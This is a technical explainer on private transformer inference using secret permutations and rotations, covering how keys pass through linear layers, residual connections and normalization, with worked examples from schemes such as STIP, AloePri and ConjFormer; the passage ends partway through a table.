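# Which secret permutations and rotations a transformer can compute under, and what they can hide

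## Scrambled inference and the meaning of an exact transform

Private inference means getting an answer from a language model on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read the question. The strongest models are far too large for a phone or a laptop, so people send their text to a provider, who can read all of it. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by allowing arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation by dividing a calculation among machines so that none of them holds the data alone. Both cryptographic methods are very slow on language models. Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023) report in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* that one such system needs 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word) with the small model GPT-2. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via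 Covariant Obfuscation* that another system takes about eight minutes per token on a model with seven billion parameters.

A faster family of schemes scrambles the data instead of encrypting it. The client multiplies the numbers inside the model by a secret matrix, the server runs nearly the ordinary computation with weights altered to match, and the client undoes the matrix at the end. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "shuffled obfuscation" for designs that combine secret linear transforms with fresh permutations. It also lists close relatives that rotate the hidden states, mix the items of a batch, or mask data while trusted hardware does part of the work. These schemes are fast because the server still does plain matrix multiplication. But a language model contains several kinds of operation, and a secret matrix that can be cleanly undone after one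 of them may corrupt the result of the next.

### Who holds what

In the usual arrangement, the client runs the first and last steps of the model and the server runs everything in between. The client splits its text into tokens and looks up each token in an embedding table, which gives a list of d numbers per token (d is 4,096 in LLaMA2-7b). Sending these lists unchanged would protect almost nothing, because the embedding tables of open models are public and the server's operator can match each list to the closest row. Running a few more layers on the client first helps little. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts with nearly perfect accuracy from hidden states, the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, in several open-weight models.

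The client multiplies the hidden states by a secret invertible matrix, the key, before sending them. When the final hidden states come back, the client removes the key, applies the model's output layer and picks the next token.

The adversary is the operator of the server. The standard assumption is that the operator is honest-but-curious, meaning that they run the agreed computation correctly but record whatever passes through and try to work out the client's tokens. In ConjFormer, the secret-rotation scheme from *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026), the operator has the architecture, the public pretrained weights, the altered weights that the client uploaded, and every scrambled hidden state. The client withholds the key and its own fine-tuned copies of the embedding table and output layer. Among other schemes, STIP (Yuan and colleagues) also hides a proprietary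 model from the server, while AloePri (Lin and colleagues) leaves the embedding step on the server and has the client send relabelled tokens.

### One pass through a transformer block

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries its state in a table X with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per feature. The model passes X through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

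In the common "pre-norm" layout, a block begins by normalizing each row. LayerNorm subtracts the row's mean and divides by its standard deviation. RMSNorm, which most recent models use, only divides by the row's root mean square. Both usually then multiply each feature by a learned factor, the gain. N denotes the normalized table.

Attention moves information between tokens. The block computes three tables: the queries NW_Q, the keys NW_K and the values NW_V. These attention keys are unrelated to the secret key. The block takes the inner product of every query with every key, divides by the square root of the head size, and in a text generator adds a mask that blocks information from later tokens. A softmax turns each row of results into positive weights that sum to one. If S is the resulting n × n table of weights, the output of attention is S(NW_V)W_O. Real models run several such heads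 in parallel, each on its own slice of the features, and most also encode each token's position in the queries and keys.

The block adds this output to X through the residual connection, and the running total X is called the residual stream. The block then normalizes again and applies the MLP, σ(NW₁)W₂. The activation function σ acts on each entry separately; ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two such intermediate tables entry by entry. The block adds the result to X and passes X on. After the last block, an output layer W_head converts each row into one score per word of the vocabulary.

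*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) writes both attention and the MLP, leaving out biases, as σ(XW_in)W_out, where the nonlinear σ is the whole multi-head attention operation in attention and an elementwise function in the MLP. The linear maps on either side of σ have weights, which can absorb a key. The division in normalization, the softmax and the activation have no weights, so nobody can retune them to compensate for what they do to a scrambled input.

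### Permutations, rotations and relabellings

Take two tokens with three features each, and write matrices row by row with semicolons between the rows:

X = [1 2 3; 4 5 6]

A feature permutation reorders the columns of X in the same way for every token. It multiplies X on the right by a d × d permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. With P = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0], the product XP is [3 1 2; 6 4 5].

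A token permutation reorders the rows of X, and so the sequence, by multiplying X on the left by an n × n matrix T. If X = [1 2 3; 4 5 6] and T = [0 1; 1 0], then TX = [4 5 6; 1 2 3].

An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QQᵀ = I, so its transpose is its inverse. Multiplying by Q preserves lengths and angles. For example, Q = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6] turns the row (3, 4) into (−1.4, 4.8), and both rows have length 5. Reflections and permutation matrices are also orthogonal. But a permutation only reorders the 3 and 4, whereas a general rotation replaces them with new numbers. Invertible matrices that aren't orthogonal may also stretch and shear.

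A vocabulary permutation relabels the tokens, like a substitution cipher, before the embedding lookup produces X. Suppose the vocabulary is cat, dog, sat, numbered 1 to 3, and the secret rule sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. The client then sends "cat sat" as (3, 2) instead of (1, 3). If the server reorders the rows of its embedding table to match, by multiplying the table on the left by the same P as above, the lookup returns exactly the rows that the original model would have used. The computation stays correct, but X is unscrambled, so the operator can match it against the public table. A vocabulary permutation is therefore useful only with a feature transform on top of it.

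### Three properties that share a vocabulary

The statement that a transformer "is equivariant" or "commutes" with a transform can mean quite different things in different papers, so three properties need separate names.

Commutation is the strictest. An operation f commutes with a key A if f(XA) = f(X)A with nothing else changed. ReLU commutes with every feature permutation because it applies the same function to each entry, but it does not commute with the rotation Q above. ReLU leaves (3, 4) unchanged, so applying ReLU and then Q gives (−1.4, 4.8), while applying Q and then ReLU gives (0, 4.8).

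A linear layer with fixed weights usually fails this test even for permutations. Let x = (1, 2), let W = [1 0; 0 10], and let P swap the two features. Then xWP = (20, 1) but xPW = (2, 10). The repair is to permute the weights as well. PᵀWP is [10 0; 0 1], and applying that to xP = (2, 1) gives (20, 1), as it should. This is conjugation, and the property is equivariance with conjugated weights. In general the input may arrive under one key A and the output leave under another key B. The server then uses W′ = A⁻¹WB, and

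(XA)(A⁻¹WB) = (XW)B.

Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, show both properties in one model. Their transformer encoder, which has no mask, commutes with token permutations without any change to its weights. They state that the plain model does not commute with feature permutations, but that the model with weights P⁻¹WP does. Yukhimchuk and colleagues give the textbook definition of equivariance as commutation, then explain that their construction relies on the version with conjugated weights.

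The remaining property is functional invariance, which means that the weights change but the same input still gives the same output, with no key needed to encode the input or decode the output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write it as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x and every setting θ of the weights, where g is the change of weights. Some of these changes are purely local. For example, an attention head computes the same function if its value projection W_V is multiplied by any invertible matrix R and its output projection W_O by R⁻¹, because (NW_V R)(R⁻¹W_O) = NW_V W_O (*On a group of invariances in a class of functions*, 2026).

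Others run through the entire model. Ashkboos and colleagues proved that a transformer with RMSNorm between its blocks (and the gains folded into the neighbouring weights) computes the same function after the replacements

W_embd → W_embd Q, W_in → QᵀW_in, W_out → W_out Q, W_head → QᵀW_head

for any orthogonal Q. They called this computational invariance, and they wanted it for compression: a well-chosen Q lets them delete up to a quarter of the parameters with little loss. *ARO* (2026) uses the same coupled rotation to study optimizers. A good part of the mathematics of scrambled inference comes from work of this kind, which has nothing to do with privacy.

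That origin matters because functional invariance alone hides no text. A server holding all four rotated matrices would take ordinary tokens and return ordinary answers. Secrecy comes from splitting the invariant model so that the client keeps W_embd Q and QᵀW_head, and the server gets only the middle, which takes XQ and returns the correct final state times Q. The middle of a functionally invariant model is therefore equivariant with conjugated weights.

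It also matters how large a piece one calls "an operation". ReLU and rotations do not commute, yet an MLP built on ReLU works under any rotation of the residual stream. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason: the input weights cancel Q before the nonlinearity and the output weights restore it afterwards,

σ(XQ·QᵀW_in)W_out Q = σ(XW_in)W_out Q.

This is enough for compression but not for privacy, because the server now computes XW_in in the clear. Hiding XW_in requires a second key inside the MLP, and that key, unlike the first, must commute with σ.

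### The general condition

One equation covers all three properties. Lin and colleagues call a scheme that satisfies it a covariant obfuscation:

f̃(φ(x), φ(θ)) = φ(f(x, θ))

Here x is the data, θ the weights, f the original operation and f̃ the operation the server runs. The letter φ stands for three maps, which may differ: one for the data, one for the weights and one for the output. Running f̃ on the scrambled data and weights must give the same result as running f on the originals and then scrambling the output. The client also needs a way to undo the output map so that it can read the answer.

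When f̃ = f, the equation reduces to commutation if the weight map is the identity and the same key acts on input and output. It becomes equivariance with conjugated weights if the weight map conjugates the weights, and functional invariance if the weights change but the input and output do not. Allowing f̃ to differ from f covers schemes that alter the architecture.

For steps without weights, Yuan and colleagues require f(Xπ) = f(X)π for the permutation π in use. This is slightly too strict as a general rule, because the output transform can differ from the input transform. For an input transform A, it is enough that some fixed invertible B satisfies f(XA) = f(X)B for every X. For example, if an activation squares each entry of its input, doubling the input quadruples the output, and dividing the next weight matrix by four corrects for this.

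### Why exactness matters

The definition of Lin and colleagues is looser than the equation above. It allows the two sides to differ by an expected distance of at most e, and the exact case is e = 0. They also prove how errors add up. If one step has error e₁ and the next has error e₂, the pair has error at most M·e₁ + e₂, where M bounds how far the scrambled second step can stretch the difference between two inputs. Take 64 steps in a row (an attention part and an MLP in each of 32 blocks), each with error e and M = 1.1. The bound for the whole chain is then about 4,400e. A bound is not a forecast, and real errors may partly cancel. Still, an exact step contributes nothing to the sum however deep the model is, and an inexact one needs an argument or an experiment to show that the damage stays small. (Exact here means exact in real arithmetic; computers round.)

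A designer has few options when a step fails the condition. The designer can change the model, as ConjFormer does with its normalization layers, or approximate, as AloePri does with a small loss of accuracy. Approximation has worked poorly in cryptographic schemes. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) notes that replacing the nonlinear steps with functions better suited to cryptography degrades the results and still takes more resources than computing those steps directly. The designer can also move the step to a machine that the client trusts, but data must then travel back and forth in every block.

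All of these have drawbacks, so it matters how much secrecy is possible without them. The keys that commute with a given step form a group, meaning that they can be combined and inverted without leaving the set. If f(XA) = f(X)A and f(XB) = f(X)B for every X, then f(XAB) = f(XA)B = f(X)AB. The group always includes the identity matrix, which hides nothing. It can also be very large. *CENTAUR* (2024), an earlier permutation scheme, counts about 2 to the power 11,372 permutations for 1,280 features. That number measures only how hard it is to guess a key blindly, and an operator who can calculate something from the scrambled states doesn't need to guess. Each kind of step in the block restricts the keys differently, and a key on the residual stream has to satisfy the restrictions of every step that reads from the stream or writes to it. The central question is which transforms meet the conditions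 of normalization, attention, the residual additions and the MLP all at once.

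## Linear layers, residual connections and the shared key

Matrix multiplication puts almost no restriction on the keys. Conjugation replaces W by U⁻¹WV, so that the input XU gives the output XWV, and it works for any invertible U and V, not only for permutations and rotations. For example, take

W = [1 2; 3 4], U = [2 1; 1 1], V = [1 1; 0 1].

Since U⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2], the server's weight is U⁻¹WV = [−2 −4; 5 11]. A token with state x = (1, 2) reaches the server as xU = (4, 3), and the server computes (7, 17). The original layer would have given xW = (7, 10), and (7, 10)V = (7, 17). Anyone who knows V can multiply the server's result by V⁻¹ to recover (7, 10).

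If the layer also adds a bias b, the server needs bV, as Yukhimchuk and colleagues write out for the orthogonal case. With b = (1, 1), the server adds (1, 2) and gets (8, 19), which is (8, 11)V.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, place this freedom in a wider classification. They define the intertwiner group of an activation σ as the set of all invertible matrices A for which some invertible B satisfies σ(xA) = σ(x)B for every x. When σ is the identity, the group contains every invertible matrix. Every nonlinear activation they list has a much smaller group.

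When one linear layer follows another, the output key of the first is the input key of the second and cancels there. A plain stack of layers could therefore use an unrelated key at every boundary. STIP, the permutation scheme of Yuan and colleagues, applies this to a model that takes both images and text. It permutes the image features with π_v and the text features with π_t. The matrix W that joins them becomes π_vᵀWπ_t, which converts between the two keys without extra computation.

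### Why the residual stream has one key

Each attention layer and each MLP in a transformer computes some f(X) and adds it to X. The addition has no weights that could convert one key to another. If X arrives under key A and f returns its output under key B, the server gets XA + f(X)B.

Suppose one token has state (1, 0) and f returns (0, 1) for it, while another has state (0, 1) and f returns (1, 0). The true sum is (1, 1) for both tokens. Let A swap the two features and let B be the identity. The server then gets (0, 2) for the first token and (2, 0) for the second. No matrix can map (1, 1) to both of these vectors, so the client has no key that decodes the result.

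The general argument is short. Suppose that XA + f(X)B = (X + f(X))C for every input, with all three keys square. Let x be one token's row of X and y its row of f(X). Then

x(A − C) + y(B − C) = 0.

If the pairs (x, y), written as rows of 2d numbers, span the 2d-dimensional space, the only solution is A = B = C. A nonlinear f generally meets this condition, but a linear f cannot, because the pairs (x, xW) span only d dimensions. Other solutions then exist. For example, if f(X) = X, the server's sum is X(A + B), which is the true sum 2X under the key (A + B)/2. Godfrey and colleagues find the same rule for ReLU networks, where layers joined by a chain of residual connections must use the same matrix.

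Lin and colleagues prove a version that also covers inexact schemes. Two scrambled operations can be summed if they share their input and output maps and the output map preserves addition. The error of the sum is then at most the sum of the two errors. Every matrix preserves addition, but adding a secret offset m does not, because y + m and z + m add up to y + z + 2m instead of y + z + m.

The rule applies to everything that writes to the stream. The embedding table writes the first state, any learned position table adds to it, and every attention layer and MLP adds its output. The model must therefore use one key U from the embedding to the output layer. ConjFormer follows this pattern, with the same rotation before and after every block and separate keys inside each block.

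Because all layers share the key U, an operator who works it out from the states at one layer can unscramble the stream at every other layer. To replace the key, the client has to upload new versions of all the attention and MLP matrices, because in an ordinary block each of them either reads from the stream or writes to it.

### Changing the key between blocks

A designer can still give each block its own key by putting a matrix on the skip path, the route by which X bypasses the block. If the stream arrives under U₀ and should leave under U₁, the server multiplies the bypassing copy by U₀⁻¹U₁:

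(XU₀)(U₀⁻¹U₁) + f(X)U₁ = (X + f(X))U₁.

Ashkboos and colleagues needed this to compress models. They wanted to rotate the states at each block onto their principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, and then delete the components with the least variance. The principal components differed from block to block, so each block needed its own rotation, and they inserted Q₀ᵀQ₁, Q₁ᵀQ₂ and so on on the skip paths. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2025), in *ProcrustesGPT*, insert matrices of the same form for a different kind of compression. They look for the rotations that make each layer's weights easiest to approximate with structured matrices that have fewer parameters.

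The conversion costs something, because the server cannot fold it into an existing weight matrix. In a standard block whose MLP is four times as wide as the stream, the weight matrices hold 12d² numbers. Two conversions, one after attention and one after the MLP, add 2d², or a sixth. (For permutation keys the conversion is itself a permutation and only moves numbers around.)

For privacy the greater problem is that the server has to hold U₀⁻¹U₁ in order to apply it. It then knows exactly how the two keys are related, even if it knows neither. Multiplying the conversion matrices in order gives

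(U₀⁻¹U₁)(U₁⁻¹U₂) = U₀⁻¹U₂,

and so on through the model. The operator can use these products to bring every state back to the first key. A model with 32 different keys then leaves the operator exactly as much to find out as a model with one.

Keys that differ between blocks make more sense when separate machines hold separate layers, because the conversion matrices on any one machine reveal only how neighbouring keys are related. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a design for collaborative training and inference, puts explicit matrices on both skip paths of a layer and updates them as the transforms change over time. If T_in is the new incoming transform and T_mid is the new transform between attention and the MLP, the first skip matrix changes from Q₁ to T_in⁻¹Q₁T_mid.

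### Wider keys

The proof that A = B = C assumed square keys, and AloePri, the scheme of Lin and colleagues, gets round it by dropping that assumption. Its keys widen the stream from d to d + 2h columns. A key P has d rows and d + 2h columns, its inverse key R has the opposite shape, and PR = I. They have the form

P = [B C E]Z, R = Zᵀ[B⁻¹; F; D],

where Z is orthogonal and the blocks satisfy CF = 0 and ED = 0. The product PR is then BB⁻¹ + CF + ED = I. The client fixes B, E, F and Z once and draws a new C for each key and a new D for each inverse key. Any key therefore cancels against any inverse key.

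A block can now write to the stream under a different key from the one already there. If X arrives under P₁ and the block writes under P₂, the next layer's R still recovers the right sum:

(XP₁ + f(X)P₂)R = X + f(X).

A toy case shows why. Suppose the key turns a number v into the pair (v, cv) for some secret c, and the reader looks only at the first entry. If x = 3 is encoded with c = 5 and f(x) = 4 with c = −2, the stream holds (3, 15) + (4, −8) = (7, 7), and the reader gets the correct value, 7. The second entry is padding that every reader ignores. In AloePri, the rotation Z mixes the padding with the real features so that the server cannot simply discard it.

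This freedom is limited because any two keys differ only in the block C. It also makes normalization inexact, because the padded row's length is no longer a fixed multiple of the original's. AloePri corrects for this using the average ratio, which leaves some error.

### The embedding table and the output head

The two ends of the model have room for a second secret. The embedding table has one row per vocabulary item and one column per feature, and the output head has one row per feature and one column per vocabulary item. A vocabulary permutation Π and a feature key U therefore act on different sides:

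W_embd → ΠW_embdU, W_head → U⁻¹W_headΠᵀ.

The server looks up rows that are already under the key U, and the scores come out in the relabelled order. Because the model's input and output use the same Π, the server can feed each token it generates back in as input. AloePri works this way, but uses its wide keys in place of U and adds Gaussian noise to both tables beforehand. Its client converts the relabelled tokens back into text, so the server receives an ordinary text prompt, though a nonsensical one, and can run standard software.

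Many models use one matrix for both the embedding and the output head, with W_head equal to the transpose of W_embd. An orthogonal key Q preserves this relationship, because the transpose of W_embdQ is QᵀW_embdᵀ, which is the head the scheme needs. If the key stretches or shears, the two transformed matrices are no longer transposes of each other, and the server must store them separately.

Yuan and colleagues decided against sending permuted tokens because each token enters the model as a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, which they argue makes the permutation easy to recover. They don't detail an attack, but a fixed relabelling is vulnerable to frequency counts. STIP therefore runs the embedding on the user's device, which takes 903 MiB of memory for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2. Some of the risk remains, because a fixed feature key also turns equal embeddings into equal scrambled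 rows. Yukhimchuk and colleagues list repeated-token patterns among the things the server can still see.

### STIP, matrix by matrix

STIP, from 2023, was the first full scheme of this kind, with a key for every weight in the transformer and a proof that the answer is unchanged. A developer owns a private model, a cloud company runs it, and users send prompts. The scheme assumes that the developer and the cloud company do not collude.

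The developer draws one permutation π for the residual stream and one permutation π_c for the output scores, and gives both to the users. For each layer the developer also draws three further permutations, π₁, π₂ and π₃, and keeps them private. A 32-layer model thus has 96 of these inner permutations. The cloud company receives only the altered weights:

| Part of the model | Altered weights |
|---|---|
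| Queries and keys | πᵀW_Qπ₁ and πᵀW_Kπ₁ |
| Values | πᵀW_Vπ₂ |
| Attention output | π₂ᵀW_Oπ |
| MLP | πᵀW₁π₃ and π₃ᵀW₂π |
| Gain γ and offset β of each LayerNorm | γπ and βπ |
| Output layer W_c | πᵀW_cπ_c |

The user embeds the prompt, reorders the features with π and sends Xπ. If F is the original model and F′ the altered one, the equivalence theorem says that

F′(Xπ)π_cᵀ = F(X).

The proof follows the data through a layer. The queries and keys come out as Qπ₁ and Kπ₁, so their inner products are Qπ₁π₁ᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ, the same as before. The softmax therefore produces the same attention weights S. The values come out as Vπ₂, the output matrix cancels π₂, and attention returns SVW_Oπ. This is under the same key as Xπ, so the two can be added. LayerNorm commutes with the permutation once γ and β are in the new order. In the MLP, ReLU commutes with π₃, and W₂ then cancels π₃ and restores π. After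 the last layer the output matrix replaces π with π_c, and the final softmax only reorders its results accordingly. (The formulas are for a single attention head. With several heads, π₁ and π₂ must not mix features from different heads.)

The user has to decode every new token and send it back in embedded form, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 rounds of communication. Yuan and colleagues measured about three seconds for such an answer over a wired connection.

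They justify the private inner permutations as protection in case π leaks. A server that has both X and Xπ can find π by matching columns. If π were the only key, the server could then unscramble every weight. The inner permutations prevent it from recovering the original matrices, but not from recovering the function they compute. After removing π, the server has W₁π₃ and π₃ᵀW₂, which form the same MLP with its hidden units in a different order. The same is true of attention. A server that poses as a user gets π, π_c and the embedding table, which give it a complete working copy of the private model. Yuan and colleagues discuss such an impostor and conclude that the parameters remain safe, but this is true only in the sense that the order of the hidden units stays secret.

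### Weights that outputs cannot determine

Reordered units are one case of a more general ambiguity, which also limits what an attacker can recover. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed that anyone with ordinary paid access to some commercial models could reconstruct the output head W_head up to an unknown d × d matrix G, recovering GW_head. They spent less than $20 to do this for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

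Part of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues prove that no attacker who sees only outputs can recover the head of a residual transformer exactly. Without normalization, the residual stream is the sum of the outputs of the embedding and the blocks, so the replacements that Ashkboos and colleagues make with a rotation work with any invertible matrix S. The model's outputs stay the same, so an attacker cannot distinguish the original model from the transformed one with any set of queries.

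With normalization, the same construction works only for orthogonal matrices, because normalization divides each state by its length and a general S changes the lengths of different states by different factors. With LayerNorm, the matrix must also map the row of all ones to itself or to its negative.

In scrambled inference, therefore, no one can recover the key from the answers alone. The key may still be at risk, because the server's operator can see much more than the answers. For example, if the original model is public, the operator can compare the altered weights with the originals.

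Carlini and colleagues also show that, under some simplifying assumptions, normalization removes the rest of the ambiguity. It places all the final states on a sphere, which the output head turns into an ellipsoid. An attacker who collects enough outputs can fit the ellipsoid and so learn how the head stretches and shears the states. The calculation needs roughly d²/2 queries and up to d⁶ steps, too many for large models, but it worked on Pythia-14M, a very small one. For d = 4,096, it would cut the number of undetermined values from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million. The remaining values describe a rotation, which the attacker cannot determine this way because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged.

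## Normalization: permutations, rotations and the all-ones direction

Linear layers work with any invertible key, and residual additions require only that all layers use the same key. Normalization is the first step that restricts which invertible matrices can be the key.

For one token with state x, let m be the mean of its d entries, |x| its length and u the row of d ones. Without gain, the two normalizations are

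norm(x) = x / √(|x|²/d + ε) (RMSNorm)

LN(x) = (x − mu) / √(|x − mu|²/d + ε) (LayerNorm).

The constant ε, often about 0.00001, prevents division by zero. LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to a centred state, so LN(x) = norm(x − mu). Both layers then multiply each feature by its gain γ, and LayerNorm usually adds an offset β.

### Permutations

Reordering the entries of x changes neither their mean nor their standard deviation. LayerNorm therefore treats each entry exactly as before, wherever it has moved to, and LN(xP) = LN(x)P for every permutation matrix P. The gain and the offset belong to particular features, so the client has to reorder them too:

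LN(xP) ∘ γP + βP = (LN(x) ∘ γ + β)P,

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Take x = (3, 1) with gain (2, 5) and no offset. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so (ignoring ε) LN(x) = (1, −1) and the layer returns (2, −5). If the client swaps the features, the server normalizes (1, 3) to (−1, 1) and multiplies by the swapped gain (5, 2). The result is (−5, 2), as it should be. With the gain in its old order, the server would get (−2, 5).

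The same argument works for RMSNorm, and Yuan and colleagues use both versions in STIP. But the reordered gain γP can reveal P. It contains the same numbers as γ, so an operator who knows γ can sort both lists and recover P wherever the values in γ are distinct. STIP assumes that the model is private. However, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned open models for their own two services, and if fine-tuning changes the gains only slightly, an operator may still be able to match them to the open models' gains.

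### Rotations

RMSNorm without gain commutes with every orthogonal matrix Q. The proof takes one line, because Q preserves length:

|xQ|² = xQQᵀxᵀ = xxᵀ = |x|².

The denominator is therefore the same for xQ as for x, so norm(xQ) = norm(x)Q. The constant ε does not affect this, because Q does not change the quantity ε is added to. Carlini et al. and Yukhimchuk et al. both prove the result with ε included.

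Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm does not commute with every rotation. Let Q = [0 1; −1 0], a rotation by 90°, which turns x = (3, 1) into (−1, 3). RMSNorm maps x to about (1.34, 0.45), which Q turns into (−0.45, 1.34), the same result as applying RMSNorm to (−1, 3). LayerNorm maps x to (1, −1), which Q turns into (1, 1), but it maps (−1, 3) to (−1, 1). LayerNorm without an offset can never produce (1, 1), because its outputs always sum to zero.

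Decoding with a different key does not help. The states (3, 1) and (−1, −3) differ by a multiple of u, so LayerNorm maps both to (1, −1). Q maps the original states to (−1, 3) and (3, −1), which LayerNorm maps to (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No output key can work for both states, because it would have to send (1, −1) to two different vectors.

### The rotations that LayerNorm allows

LayerNorm treats the all-ones direction u differently from all others. Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along u, so a key can work only if it keeps that component separate from the rest.

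To find the exact condition, suppose that Q is orthogonal and LN(xQ) = LN(x)Q for every x. Centring u gives the zero vector, so LN(u) = 0 and LN(uQ) = LN(u)Q = 0. The entries of uQ must then all be equal, so uQ = cu for some number c. Since Q preserves length, c is 1 or −1.

Conversely, suppose that uQ = u or uQ = −u. Split x into mu and the remainder z = x − mu, whose entries sum to zero. This means that z is perpendicular to u. Q preserves angles, so zQ is perpendicular to uQ and hence to u, and its entries also sum to zero. Centring xQ then leaves exactly zQ, and

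LN(xQ) = norm(zQ) = norm(z)Q = LN(x)Q.

The orthogonal keys that commute with LayerNorm are thus exactly those that send the all-ones vector to itself or to its negative.

Every permutation satisfies the condition, because reordering a row of ones changes nothing. So do many matrices that mix features. One example in three dimensions is a rotation by 60° around the all-ones axis:

Q = ⅓ [2 2 −1; −1 2 2; 2 −1 2].

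Each column of Q sums to 1, so uQ = u. Q rotates the state (3, 0, 0) to (2, 2, −1). Centring the original state gives (2, −1, −1), and centring the rotated state gives (1, 1, −2). Both centred states have standard deviation √2, and applying Q to (2, −1, −1) also gives (1, 1, −2).

To draw such a key at random, the client can take a fixed orthogonal matrix H whose first row is u/√d, draw a random orthogonal matrix R of size d − 1, and use Q = HᵀKH, where K is block diagonal with ±1 in the top left and R in the bottom right. An orthogonal matrix of size d has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, so the LayerNorm keys have (d − 1)(d − 2)/2, because R has size d − 1. With 4,096 features, RMSNorm keys have 8,386,560 free parameters and LayerNorm keys have 8,382,465, which is 4,095 fewer. Permutations have no continuous parameters, since there are finitely many of them.

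### The gain

Even with RMSNorm, a separate gain for each feature limits which rotations work. Let Γ be the diagonal matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The server computes norm(xQ)Γ = norm(x)QΓ, but the correct result under the key is norm(x)ΓQ. These agree for every x only if QΓ = ΓQ. In row i and column j, QΓ has the entry q_ij γ_j and ΓQ has γ_i q_ij, so q_ij must be zero wherever γ_i and γ_j differ. If all the gains are different, Q can only flip signs. If they are all equal, as in ConjFormer, which uses a single scalar gain, every rotation works.

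Suppose x = (1, 1), the gain is (1, 2) and the key is Q = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6]. The true output is (1, 2), which the key rotates to (−1, 2). The server receives xQ = (−0.2, 1.4), which already has a root mean square of 1, and multiplies it by the gain to get (−0.2, 2.8) instead of (−1, 2).

One could repair this by replacing the gain with the full matrix

QᵀΓQ = [1.64 −0.48; −0.48 1.36],

which does turn (−0.2, 1.4) into (−1, 2). But giving this matrix to the server would be a serious mistake. Its eigenvalues are the gains and its eigenvectors are the rows of Q. An operator could compute them with a standard routine, put them in order by comparing the eigenvalues with the public gains, and so learn the whole key except for the sign of each row.

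The safe repair is to fold the gain into the linear layer that follows. If that layer has weights W, then

(norm(x)Γ)W = norm(x)(ΓW).

The client folds the gains into the weights by replacing W with ΓW, sets every gain to 1, and conjugates the new weights with Q. An offset β contributes a constant βW, which the client adds to the layer's bias. Folding also removes the separate list of gains that exposes a permutation key.

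In pre-norm models there is always a linear layer to fold into, as *MXNorm* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compute normalization, points out for attention and the MLP. After the last normalization it is the output layer. The same method works for normalizations off the residual stream. *TPLA* (2025), a method for splitting attention across several processors, rotates a compressed vector inside the attention layer. It absorbs the rotation into the matrix before the RMSNorm, and the inverse rotation and the gain into the matrix after it. (Some models also normalize queries and keys inside each head, which restricts the inner keys and not the one on the stream.)

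*How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) describes folding geometrically. RMSNorm with a gain places every state on an ellipsoid. Folding the gain into the attention weights leaves the states on a sphere, and the weights then apply the stretching. A rotation maps the sphere to itself but generally changes the ellipsoid's orientation.

Carlini and colleagues avoid folding by leaving the gain where it is and changing the next weights to Γ⁻¹QᵀΓW. The product is the same, since

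norm(x)QΓ · Γ⁻¹QᵀΓW = norm(x)ΓW.

Unlike folding, this version requires every gain to be nonzero. With either method, a model that uses one matrix for both its embedding table and its output layer needs two separate matrices on the server, because the output layer absorbs the final gain and the embedding table does not. The client can avoid the need for a second matrix by doing the last normalization itself.

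### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

A designer who wants arbitrary rotations in a LayerNorm model can first convert it to RMSNorm. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) explains why this is possible. Adding the same number to every feature does not change the output of LayerNorm. In a pre-norm model, every layer that reads the residual stream reads it through LayerNorm, so the stream's mean does not affect the model's output and can be removed earlier. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the stream stays centred if the embedding and every block's output are centred.

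Ashkboos and colleagues build the subtraction into the weights:

1. Write the subtraction of the mean as a matrix, M = I − uᵀu/d, so that xM = x − mu.
2. Multiply everything that writes to the stream by M on the right. W_embd becomes W_embd M, W_out becomes W_out M, and an output bias b_out becomes b_out M.
3. Replace every LayerNorm with RMSNorm. The states now have mean zero, so the two are the same apart from the gain and the offset.
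4. Fold each gain into the weights that follow, so that W_in becomes ΓW_in. The final gain goes into W_head, and any offsets go into the biases.

With two features, M = [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]. Suppose the stream holds (3, 1) and a block adds (2, 6). The original model computes (5, 7), and LayerNorm centres it to (−1, 1). In the converted model, the stream holds (1, −1) and the block adds (−2, 2), so the sum is (−1, 1), which is already centred. The conversion is exact and needs no retraining.

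### The computational invariance theorem

The theorem of Ashkboos and colleagues now applies. Each matrix W that writes to the stream becomes WQ, and each matrix W that reads from it becomes QᵀW. Each output bias b_out becomes b_out Q, while the input biases and the bias of the output layer do not change.

The proof follows the data through the network. If the original embedding step gives X, the new one gives XQ. RMSNorm commutes with Q, so its output is norm(X)Q. The new input weights cancel the rotation, because norm(X)Q · QᵀW_in = norm(X)W_in. The attention operation or activation therefore receives the same input as before. If the original block outputs Z, the new output weights and bias give ZQ. The residual addition gives XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q, which is the original result multiplied by the same key. The same argument applies to each block, and at the end W_head cancels the last Q.

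For a model that originally used LayerNorm, the conversion and the rotation combine as follows. In each case, Γ is the gain of the normalization just before the weights.

| Part of the model | Original | Converted and rotated |
|---|---|---|
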